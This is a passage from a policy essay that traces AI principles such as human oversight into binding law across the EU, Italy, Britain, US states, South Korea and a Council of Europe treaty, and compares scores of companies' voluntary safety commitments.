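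A study that began with the enabling law might find larger effects, or might find that the laws also have little effect. Data on whether each promise had a deadline, and what followed if the legislature missed it, would be even more useful, but none of these studies records it. Until someone collects it, the best-supported statistical finding for AI principles is probably the one about organisations. A promise of safe or transparent AI resembles the rights that did worst, because it mostly protects scattered individuals, many of whom will never know that a system affected them.

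## From AI principles to binding rules in the European Union and Italy

Many AI principles documents include human oversight, the idea that people should be able to supervise an AI system and overrule it. In the European Union (EU), it began as a voluntary guideline in 2019. In 2024 it became an article of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, with fines for companies that ignore it. As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with that article.

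### How human oversight became Article 14

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements was human agency and oversight. The experts described three forms of oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, though the experts thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. A human "on the loop" takes part in the design and monitors the system at work. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and can decide not to use it. The less oversight people could exercise, the more testing the experts wanted beforehand. Their checklist also included a question about whether there was a stop button.

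Suppose a firm in Bologna used software to rank job applicants in 2019. Its managers could read the guidelines and decide that checking the results once a month was enough. EU data protection law already gave people a qualified right not to face important decisions made by a machine alone, but it was unclear how far this protected an applicant if a manager had glanced at the ranking before rejecting her.

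The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act turned the guideline into a draft duty by making it much narrower. Article 14 covered only "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, or in certain regulated products such as lifts. It required the person supervising such a system to be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too readily, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

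Legislators softened parts of this in the final Act of June 2024. The supervisor must "properly" rather than "fully" understand the system, and oversight must be proportionate to the risk. Legislators also added a duty in Article 26 that matters a good deal in Bologna. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

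The OECD's principle on overriding AI systems left five questions open. The texts on human oversight answered the same questions gradually.

| Question for a rule | 2019 guidelines | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Mainly the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market | The provider and the organisation that uses the system |
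| What must they do? | Choose a suitable form of oversight | Enable a person to understand, override and stop the system | The same, in proportion to risk, and appoint competent people |
| By when? | No date | Two years after the law's entry into force | August 2026 or 2027, since postponed |
| Who checks? | The organisation itself | The provider first in most cases, then national authorities | The same |
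| With what penalty? | None | Up to €20 million or 4% of world turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% |

Article 14 does not apply directly to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of these models have separate duties, which are stricter for models above a compute threshold.

### The missing standards

The final text of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it does not specify how long a recruiter should spend on each applicant, or how an inspector can tell whether the recruiter is exercising judgement or just approving the system's ranking.

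Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, by the end of April 2025. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act it covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it must show in another way that its oversight is good enough.

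The standards bodies missed the deadline. They did not put a draft out for public consultation until October 2025, and that draft covered quality management. The following month, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, none of the ten subjects had a finished standard.

Article 14 is still closer to Article 21 of Italy's constitution, on free speech, than to the constitution's articles on the regions. A court could apply it without any technical standard, as Italian judges could have applied Article 21 in 1950, and the Act did not delay the duties until the standards were ready. Companies and the Commission nevertheless came to treat the standards as necessary for the duties to work.

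### The postponement

In July 2025, a Commission spokesman ruled out a two-year pause that dozens of large European companies had requested. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so they made those two deadlines the start dates.

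| Duties | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models; national authorities and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a short grace period for marking the output of generators already on sale |
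| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, Fabi (2026) told Italian businesses in July that the transparency duties would start on time and that fines could reach 7% of turnover. The highest rate is for banned practices. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai Act, cosa slitta e cosa cambia davvero per aziende e startup* (2026), the lawyer Giulio Coraggio said the calendar had changed but not the responsibilities.

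The Commission's main reason was that the standards were late and many member states had not appointed their authorities, so companies would face higher costs and unclear legal requirements. The argument is reasonable, especially for small firms. A large developer can pay lawyers to work out what effective oversight means, but a small supplier of applicant-ranking software might build the wrong controls and have to rebuild them when the standard appears.

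More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions attacked the wider omnibus package as a rollback of rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned about how a delay would affect fundamental rights while the technology was changing so fast. The Commission's reasoning also creates an incentive to finish the standards late. Many of the people who write them come from companies and consultancies, and some work for firms that would gain if late standards postponed the duties. Nothing suggests that this incentive caused the first delay, which is explained by the difficulty of the work, but it is a reason to prefer fixed dates.

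The delay also permanently exempts some products. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from most of them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A program for ranking job applicants that went on sale in early 2027 would originally have had to comply with Article 14 immediately. Now private employers could use it for years without those controls, as long as the supplier made only minor updates.

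The EU took about 38 months to get from the proposed AI Act to the final one, but only about eight to postpone part of it. The postponed duties would otherwise have begun automatically in August 2026, so legislators who wanted a delay had to act quickly. Italy's parliament was similarly quick to postpone the first date for regional elections.

### Eight years and eight months

The lag for human oversight was five years and two months, from the guidelines of April 2019 to the adoption of the Act in June 2024. Italy took about as long to pass the law on its Constitutional Court, but the median Italian lag was 22 years.

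The wait until companies must comply is longer. Under the original calendar, it would have been seven years and four months for uses such as hiring. It is now eight years and eight months for those uses, and nine years and four months for AI in regulated products. Counting from the OECD's May 2019 Recommendation would shorten each figure by about six weeks. No authority can fine a company under Article 14 before December 2027, so the first enforcement must come later still.

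The Act also makes human oversight more binding than some of the experts' other six requirements. It leaves societal and environmental well-being, for example, largely to voluntary codes.

### Italy's own AI law

The AI Act applies directly in Italy, but the Italian government also wanted a national law. It sent a bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, and parliament gave final approval on 17 September 2025. The Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official gazette, published the text on 25 September as Law 132, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The law took effect on 10 October, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025).

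Law 132 is partly a set of AI principles written as a statute. Article 3 requires developers and users to respect human autonomy and ensure human oversight and intervention. Two paragraphs later, it provides that the law creates no new duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. The Court of Cassation of 1950 would readily have classed the autonomy and oversight requirement as programmatic.

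Other parts of the law applied at once. Doctors must make the final decision about treatment, and only a magistrate may interpret the law, weigh evidence and issue a ruling. A public official who uses AI remains solely responsible for the decision. The law also made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or voice recordings of them without their consent. Prosecutors could bring charges under that article without waiting for another law.

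For most of the rest, parliament authorised the government to issue legislative decrees, which are laws made under a power limited in time and purpose. Under Article 24, the government had twelve months, until 10 October 2026, to give the authorities their powers, regulate police use of AI, and settle criminal and civil liability. The government used two decrees.

Radiocor's *AI* reports that the cabinet gave both draft decrees preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, exactly eight months after the law took effect. The dates the drafts went to parliament appear in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), for Decree 160, and in its text of the draft of Decree 179. The gazette references come from NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) and Studio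 Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026).

| Step in 2026 | Decree 160 | Decree 179 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Police use, crimes, liability | Authorities, penalties, training, work |
| Preliminary cabinet approval | 10 June | 10 June |
| Draft sent to the Senate | 24 June | 3 July |
| Date of the decree | 9 September | 7 October |
| Official gazette | No. 214, 15 September | No. 234, 8 October |
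| In force | 30 September | 23 October |
| Time left before 10 October | 31 days | 3 days |

A decree meets the deadline if the president of the republic issues it before the power ends, so Decree 179 was in time even though it took effect afterwards.

The government could have gained time by sending the drafts later. Article 24 would have extended the deadline for the liability rules by sixty days if parliament's sixty-day comment period had ended after the deadline or less than thirty days before it. For Decree 160, that period ended on 23 August, too early to trigger the extension. A general law of 2012 contains a similar rule for measures that adapt Italian law to EU law, with a forty-day comment period. For Decree 179, that period ended on 12 August. Without an extension, the margin therefore seems to have been three days.

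### What the decrees made enforceable

Decree 179 gives two existing agencies the power to apply the AI Act in Italy. Studio Cataldi explains that the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) supervises the bodies that certify AI systems, while the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) oversees the market and deals with the EU. The central bank and the financial market and insurance regulators cover AI in finance, and the privacy authority covers biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. Law 132 had required the government to allow unannounced inspections.

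The decree also protects the applicant in Bologna. It bars AI from deciding whom to hire, discipline or dismiss, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026), a summary of an article in the newspaper Linkiesta. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* (2026) adds that sanctions based on unlawful use of AI are void, and that employees can ask how much AI influenced a decision. The decree gives Italian workers a form of human oversight thirteen months before Article 14 applies. But it doesn't require the software to have a stop function, and employers may still argue about how closely a manager must review a ranking for the decision to count as human.

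Decree 160 adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code, which makes it a crime not to adopt the safety or human oversight measures required for high-risk AI when this endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to the security of the state, according to NT+ Diritto. If the required measures are those of the AI Act, the EU's postponement means companies do not have to adopt them until December 2027, and a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict anyone for omitting them before then.

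The rules on compensation look more useful in the short term. A person harmed by an AI system can demand its technical documentation, sue near home and claim directly from the insurer. The court presumes that a breach of the rules caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. Fragala, in *Italy's AI framework*, stresses that companies will need up-to-date records showing that their safeguards work. The negligence claim that Italian wage cases suggested for AI is therefore now easier to bring in Italy, although the presumption too depends on which duties already apply.

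### What remains undone

Article 16 of Law 132 gave the government a separate power, with the same twelve-month limit, to regulate the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. Neither draft cites Article 16, although Studio Cataldi notes that Decree 179 extends trade-secret protection to components of AI training. Any unused part of the power expired on 10 October, unless a draft went to parliament late enough to extend the deadline to 9 December.

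The law also set shorter deadlines for ministers. The labour minister had 90 days to define the membership and tasks of an observatory on AI at work, and the health minister had 120 days to simplify rules on research data. Both ministers keep these powers after the deadline, and the law sets no consequence for being late. Comparing how often ministers miss such deadlines with how often governments let a power expire would test the effect of expiry much better than two decrees can.

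Parliament also ruled out new spending on the decrees, so AgID and ACN must take on inspections, penalties and the certification system with their existing staff and budgets.

### Why Italy met this deadline

Article 76 of the 1948 constitution lets parliament delegate lawmaking only for a limited time and defined purposes. A decree issued after the deadline can be annulled, and the government would then have to ask parliament for a new power. Law 132 had taken sixteen months to pass, so ministers had good reason to avoid asking again. The dates fit this explanation well. The government went eight months without an approved draft, then completed every formal step in the last four. In July the conference of state, regions and municipalities held an extraordinary session on Decree 160 (Conferenza Unificata, *Parere, ai sensi dell’articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025*, 2026).

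A lapse only worries a government that wants the power. Ministers had a similar one over collective agreements and abandoned the plan.

The government largely wrote the AI rules itself. Parliament's committees could comment on the drafts but could not amend or block them, and after sixty days the government could issue the liability rules without their opinion. The bills on the Constitutional Court and the regions, by contrast, had needed the votes of both chambers. The AI procedure is faster but provides weaker scrutiny. The government defined new crimes with sentences of up to ten years, and no member of parliament voted on their final wording.

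EU law also required Italy to act. The government's draft *Relazione tecnica* (2026) for Decree 179 notes that the AI Act leaves member states to designate authorities and adopt the measures needed to apply it. The EU's deadline for naming authorities and setting penalties was 2 August 2025, but Italy named AgID and ACN more than two months late, and the decree setting out their powers took effect almost fifteen months late. Italy risked only slow infringement proceedings for the delay. It missed the EU deadline but met the domestic one with three days to spare, so EU law probably put the subject on the agenda, and the lapse explains the timing.

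EU law does not explain everything in the decrees either. The Commission had withdrawn its proposal on civil liability for AI in 2025, so Italy had no EU duty to make it easier for victims to sue.

The EU rules gave the government a more direct motive to legislate on police use of AI. The AI Act bans real-time biometric identification by police in public places unless a national law allows it for certain serious purposes. Until Italy passed such a law, its police could not lawfully use the technology this way, so delay restricted the state, unlike the delay over the regions, which had preserved its power. Decree 160 now allows police use with a judge's or prosecutor's authorisation.

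### Whether the comparison with the regions is fair

Comparing twelve months for the decrees with twenty-two years for the regions makes the AI rules look better than they should. Unlike the regions, AgID and ACN already existed and answer to the government, so giving them more tasks did not create a rival to it.

The start dates differ too. The wait for the regions is measured from the constitution, but the wait for the decrees is measured from a detailed statute that parliament had already passed. If the wait for the Italian AI rules is measured instead from the EU guidelines of 2019, it lasted about seven and a half years, until Decree 179 took effect.

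A later stage in the history of the regions offers a fairer comparison. The law of May 1970 that completed their legal framework gave the government two years to transfer state functions to them by decree. The government issued the main decrees in January 1972, a few months early. So the same device worked even when ministries had to give up some of their own powers, but only after parliament had made the difficult political decision. The ministries also kept many of their powers, and in 1975 parliament ordered a second, broader transfer.

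If the explanation for Italy's old delays is right, AI rules that constrain the government itself should be the slowest to arrive. Law 132 partly supports this. The crime of spreading harmful deepfakes took effect with the law, while the rules for ordinary policing came a year later and mostly grant permission. The law excludes the intelligence services, the armed forces and some police work on national security from its scope, but still requires them to respect fundamental rights. A separate regulation is to set out how the law's principles apply to the intelligence services, but the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale gives no deadline for it.

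## AI principles and statutes in Britain, US states, South Korea and by treaty

While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Britain decided not to pass a similar law. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply these in their own fields and ruled out a new AI regulator.

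### Britain's five principles

The government argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and would make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. It also thought that specialised regulators were best placed to work out what the principles meant in their own sectors. The white paper also recorded complaints from businesses that the lack of general rules on AI left them uncertain, and that this could itself stifle innovation.

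After an initial period, ministers expected to introduce a law, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator under such a duty must take the principles into account but can still decide that something else matters more. The government set no date for the law and said it would drop the idea if its own monitoring showed that the principles worked without legislation. Unlike South Africa's parliament in 2000, it faced no consequences for waiting.

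In February 2024 the UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) told regulators that the principles were voluntary and that each regulator could decide how to consider them. The competition authority had already acted by reviewing the market for large AI models, and the data protection authority by updating its guidance on fairness. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to the public consultation, noted that many respondents saw benefits in a statutory duty, but kept the voluntary approach "under review". For the most capable models, it accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and it made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop them, once governments understood the risks better.

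Labour won the general election that July with a manifesto promising binding regulation for those companies. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee, whose members come from three parties, listed ten gaps. For example, Britain has no legal definition of acceptable risk, and the government has no power to demand access to a model before release or to halt its deployment.

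Ministers now talk more readily about legislation. In September a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

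The bill closest to becoming law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is narrower. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and makes them report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore using the same system for reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. The bill will therefore need further rules to specify exactly what must be reported. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) records that the Commons considered changes from the House of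 Lords on 24 November. The bill had not yet passed when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about it on 30 November.

The government's reasons for not legislating have also changed. In 2023 it thought a law would come too early, and now it doubts that a national law would work. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI. This is a strong argument, since the committee itself points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But Reynolds's argument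 is weaker against the more modest powers on the committee's list. Britain could require any company that sells a model there to report incidents or let officials test the model, much as the EU regulates foreign companies that sell in its market.

Narayan's speech contains a better argument for going slowly on statutes. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that expertise matters as much as law, and Britain has expertise in its AI Security Institute, which has more than a hundred technical specialists. His conclusion is incomplete because the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute's staff test models only when companies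 let them.

Narayan could cite a British ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The ban fits the pattern in Italy's record, where rules came early if they burdened few powerful interests. But the general duty on regulators is still not in place three years and eight months after the white paper.

### From the Seoul commitments to state law

Two American states have acted faster on one of the promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. When the summit ended, the UK government said that leading developers without a published safety framework would publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Freshfields notes that each framework was to include the risk thresholds the companies had promised to set. No authority could fine a company for failing to publish a framework or for ignoring one it had published.

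California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to California's law.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to sign | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million a year | Much the same group |
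| Publish a framework and follow it | Promised | Required | Required |
| Report serious incidents | No fixed procedure | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Hold back a model if the risk stays intolerable | Promised | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
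| Start | May 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, publish and comply with its framework. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches.

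The Californian legislators therefore penalised companies for breaking their own published frameworks. Italian judges had similarly given legal force to privately agreed wages. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing such a model would break Californian law. The same release may be lawful if the company first rewrites that passage and publishes its reasons.

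The fines are also small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 covers, while the EU's AI Act allows up to 3% for a breach of its rules on human oversight. Fines for several violations could add up, and a court case would be embarrassing, so companies are probably under more pressure to comply than the size of a single fine suggests.

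Both states had considered stricter laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before signing SB 53. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It included a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%.

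The part of the Seoul promise that became law, publishing a safety framework, was also the easiest for companies to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before Seoul, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The harder part, not releasing a model when its risks remain too high, is binding only as far as a company has written it into its own framework. Similarly, Italy's 2025 law on workers taking part in management passed without the compulsory seats for workers.

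A defender of SB 53 could reasonably answer that in 2025 nobody knew how to define an unreasonable risk well enough for a court. On this view, published frameworks and incident reports give legislators the evidence they need to write a stricter rule later. That would be a good reason to start with disclosure, provided legislators eventually write that rule.

Federal politicians tried and failed to stop state laws of this kind in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after it, as planned.

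### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea has a general AI statute like the EU's, but much lighter. The government published national AI ethics standards in December 2020, with three principles and ten requirements, including safety, transparency and accountability. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

The act leaves many details to a presidential decree, which the cabinet can issue without another vote in the assembly. The act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but leaves the compute threshold for this duty to the decree. The decree also specifies which foreign companies need a representative in South Korea and how companies must label AI-made content. The government had the decree ready when the act began to apply, so South Korea avoided the decades-long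 wait for implementing rules that Italians had after 1948.

Since January, a bank in Busan that uses AI to screen loan applicants has had to tell them so in advance. It also has to manage the system's risks, assign people to supervise it and keep records. The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches of these legal duties and order the bank to correct or stop them.

South Korea's AI act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for only three violations: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A bank that neglects human supervision therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to improve. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, lasting until late January 2027 or later, during which it would impose no fines and would investigate only serious cases, such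 as those involving deaths.

The grace period is sensible because small companies need time to learn what the decree requires. The EU postponed the duties themselves, whereas South Korean companies already have to comply and are spared only the immediate threat of a fine. This difference could help an applicant who sued the bank over an unfair refusal, because a judge could presumably take the breach into account.

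South Korea's act also exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, and Italy similarly exempted its armed forces and intelligence services.

### A treaty that tells states to legislate

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. Its first article requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention. The convention covers matters including transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated.

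This treaty is the closest counterpart in AI policy to a programmatic norm, since it sets obligations for the state and leaves the means of meeting them to later law. It is legally binding, unlike the OECD's Recommendation or the Seoul commitments, so a country that ratifies it and does nothing breaks international law.

The convention gives states considerable discretion. The word "maintain" allows a government to argue that its existing laws are enough. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other appropriate measures. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

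Crisafulli held that a programmatic norm has legal effects even before its enabling law is passed. The convention can likewise impose a legal duty on the legislature of any country that ratifies it, and it can often guide judges in interpreting other laws. Whether it can invalidate a conflicting law depends on the country. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until parliament passes a statute to implement it. Since 2001, Italy's constitution has required laws to respect international obligations, and the Constitutional Court can annul a statute that violates a treaty binding on Italy.

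The convention has no court of its own. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. A government that has done little to carry out the convention will therefore mostly face questions from other governments.

None of this applies until the convention enters into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day. Within a year it had more than a dozen signatories but not the ratifications it needed. Ratifying usually requires a vote in parliament, and a signature alone commits a government to little.

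### How long AI principles have waited

The table gives the time from each principle to its law and to the date when people must comply, rounded to the nearest month. The last column measures the same laws from May 2019, when the OECD adopted its Recommendation.

| Principle and starting text | Law | Lag to the law | Lag to application | Lag to the law from May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks: Seoul, May 2024 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 7 months | 6 years 4 months |
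| Safety frameworks: Seoul, May 2024 | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 1 year 7 months | 2 years 7 months | 6 years 7 months |
| South Korea's ethics standards, December 2020 | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | 4 years | 5 years 1 month | 5 years 7 months |
| Human oversight: EU guidelines, April 2019 | EU AI Act, June 2024 | 5 years 2 months | 8 years 8 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Human oversight: EU guidelines, April 2019 | Italy's Decree 179, October 2026 | 7 years 6 months | 7 years 6 months | 7 years 5 months |
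| Britain's five principles, March 2023 | None | 3 years 8 months so far | – | 7 years 6 months so far |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | Left to each party | No single figure | – | – |

The median lag of the five completed laws is four years, compared with 22 years for the best-known Italian provisions, but this result depends heavily on the choice of starting document. California is the fastest of the five when its lag is counted from the Seoul commitments. If all five are counted from the OECD text, California drops to third, the EU moves from fourth to first, and the median rises to six years and four months.

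Both starting points have some basis, but each can distort the measured delay between principle and law. The OECD's Recommendation called for accountability and safety in 2019, but it contained nothing about companies publishing safety frameworks, so it seems unfair to count California as late from that date. Starting from the Seoul commitments makes a law that follows soon afterwards look faster than it was, because some companies already had frameworks by then and the commitments partly wrote down existing practice. The most defensible rule is probably to start from the first text that contains the specific duty, and to show how much the delay changes with an earlier one.

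The median also leaves out principles that never became law. The OECD added its wording on overriding harmful systems in May 2024, and that summer California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the requirement isn't counted. If he had signed it, the table would include a lag of less than five months. The table also omits the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because it records the Seoul commitments as becoming law in both states without showing which half of the promise did.

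Adding Britain to the missing cases counted puts the median wait between three years ten months and four years seven months, depending on when Britain legislates. If we also add the shutdown requirement and the promise to hold back a model, and if these two and Britain all take longer than Italy's seven and a half years, the median of the eight cases rises to six years and four months, even with the original starting dates. AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 173 sets of guidelines suggests that many more such cases exist. For a fair count, researchers would choose a list of principles in advance and track each one in every country that adopted it, including countries that never passed a law.

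## What binds AI companies while principles wait for a statute

While Italians waited for new laws after 1948, they still lived under the old ones, including much fascist legislation. Similarly, an AI company in a country without an AI statute must still follow laws on personal data, negligence and exports. It has often also promised publicly to act on AI principles before any law requires it to.

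In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Apple joined them in July 2024.

### How far companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the safety frameworks that companies published after the May 2024 Seoul summit.

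| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 16 | 12 |
| Evidence | Documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024 | The text of each framework |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% |
| Benchmark | The wording of the commitments | Risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
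| Typical score | Mean of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Range | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |

The benchmarks differ so much that nobody should read the two rows of scores as a decline from 53% to 18%.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs for the White House commitments. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

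The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that would let a thief run a model. Eleven of the 16 published no evidence that they had kept this promise. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits the reported scores, because five companies scored above zero and none above two-thirds, so the average can't be higher than about 21%.

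A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its weights well but score zero because it sensibly keeps its methods private. The scoring could also be too generous. Companies whose models don't produce images or sound got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

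The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the 53% reflects what companies would have done anyway.

The Seoul scores are low partly by design. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, call their benchmark aspirational and acknowledge that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare each company with what others already do. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

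Much of the gap comes from wording that leaves companies free to decide later. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own framework. Six other companies that had promised a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one. (Some of the 18 companies signed after the summit.)

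These scores rate companies' documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's tests, although it promised in its framework to share such results. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking limits, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, omitted them.

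SaferAI is not fully independent either. One of the study's co-authors had led the work that supplied the benchmark, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. But SaferAI disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring.

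Frameworks also change faster than researchers can audit them. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version includes a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and rules on outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic needed no one's vote to make the change, whether it strengthened or weakened the policy.

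### Whether a written code changes decisions

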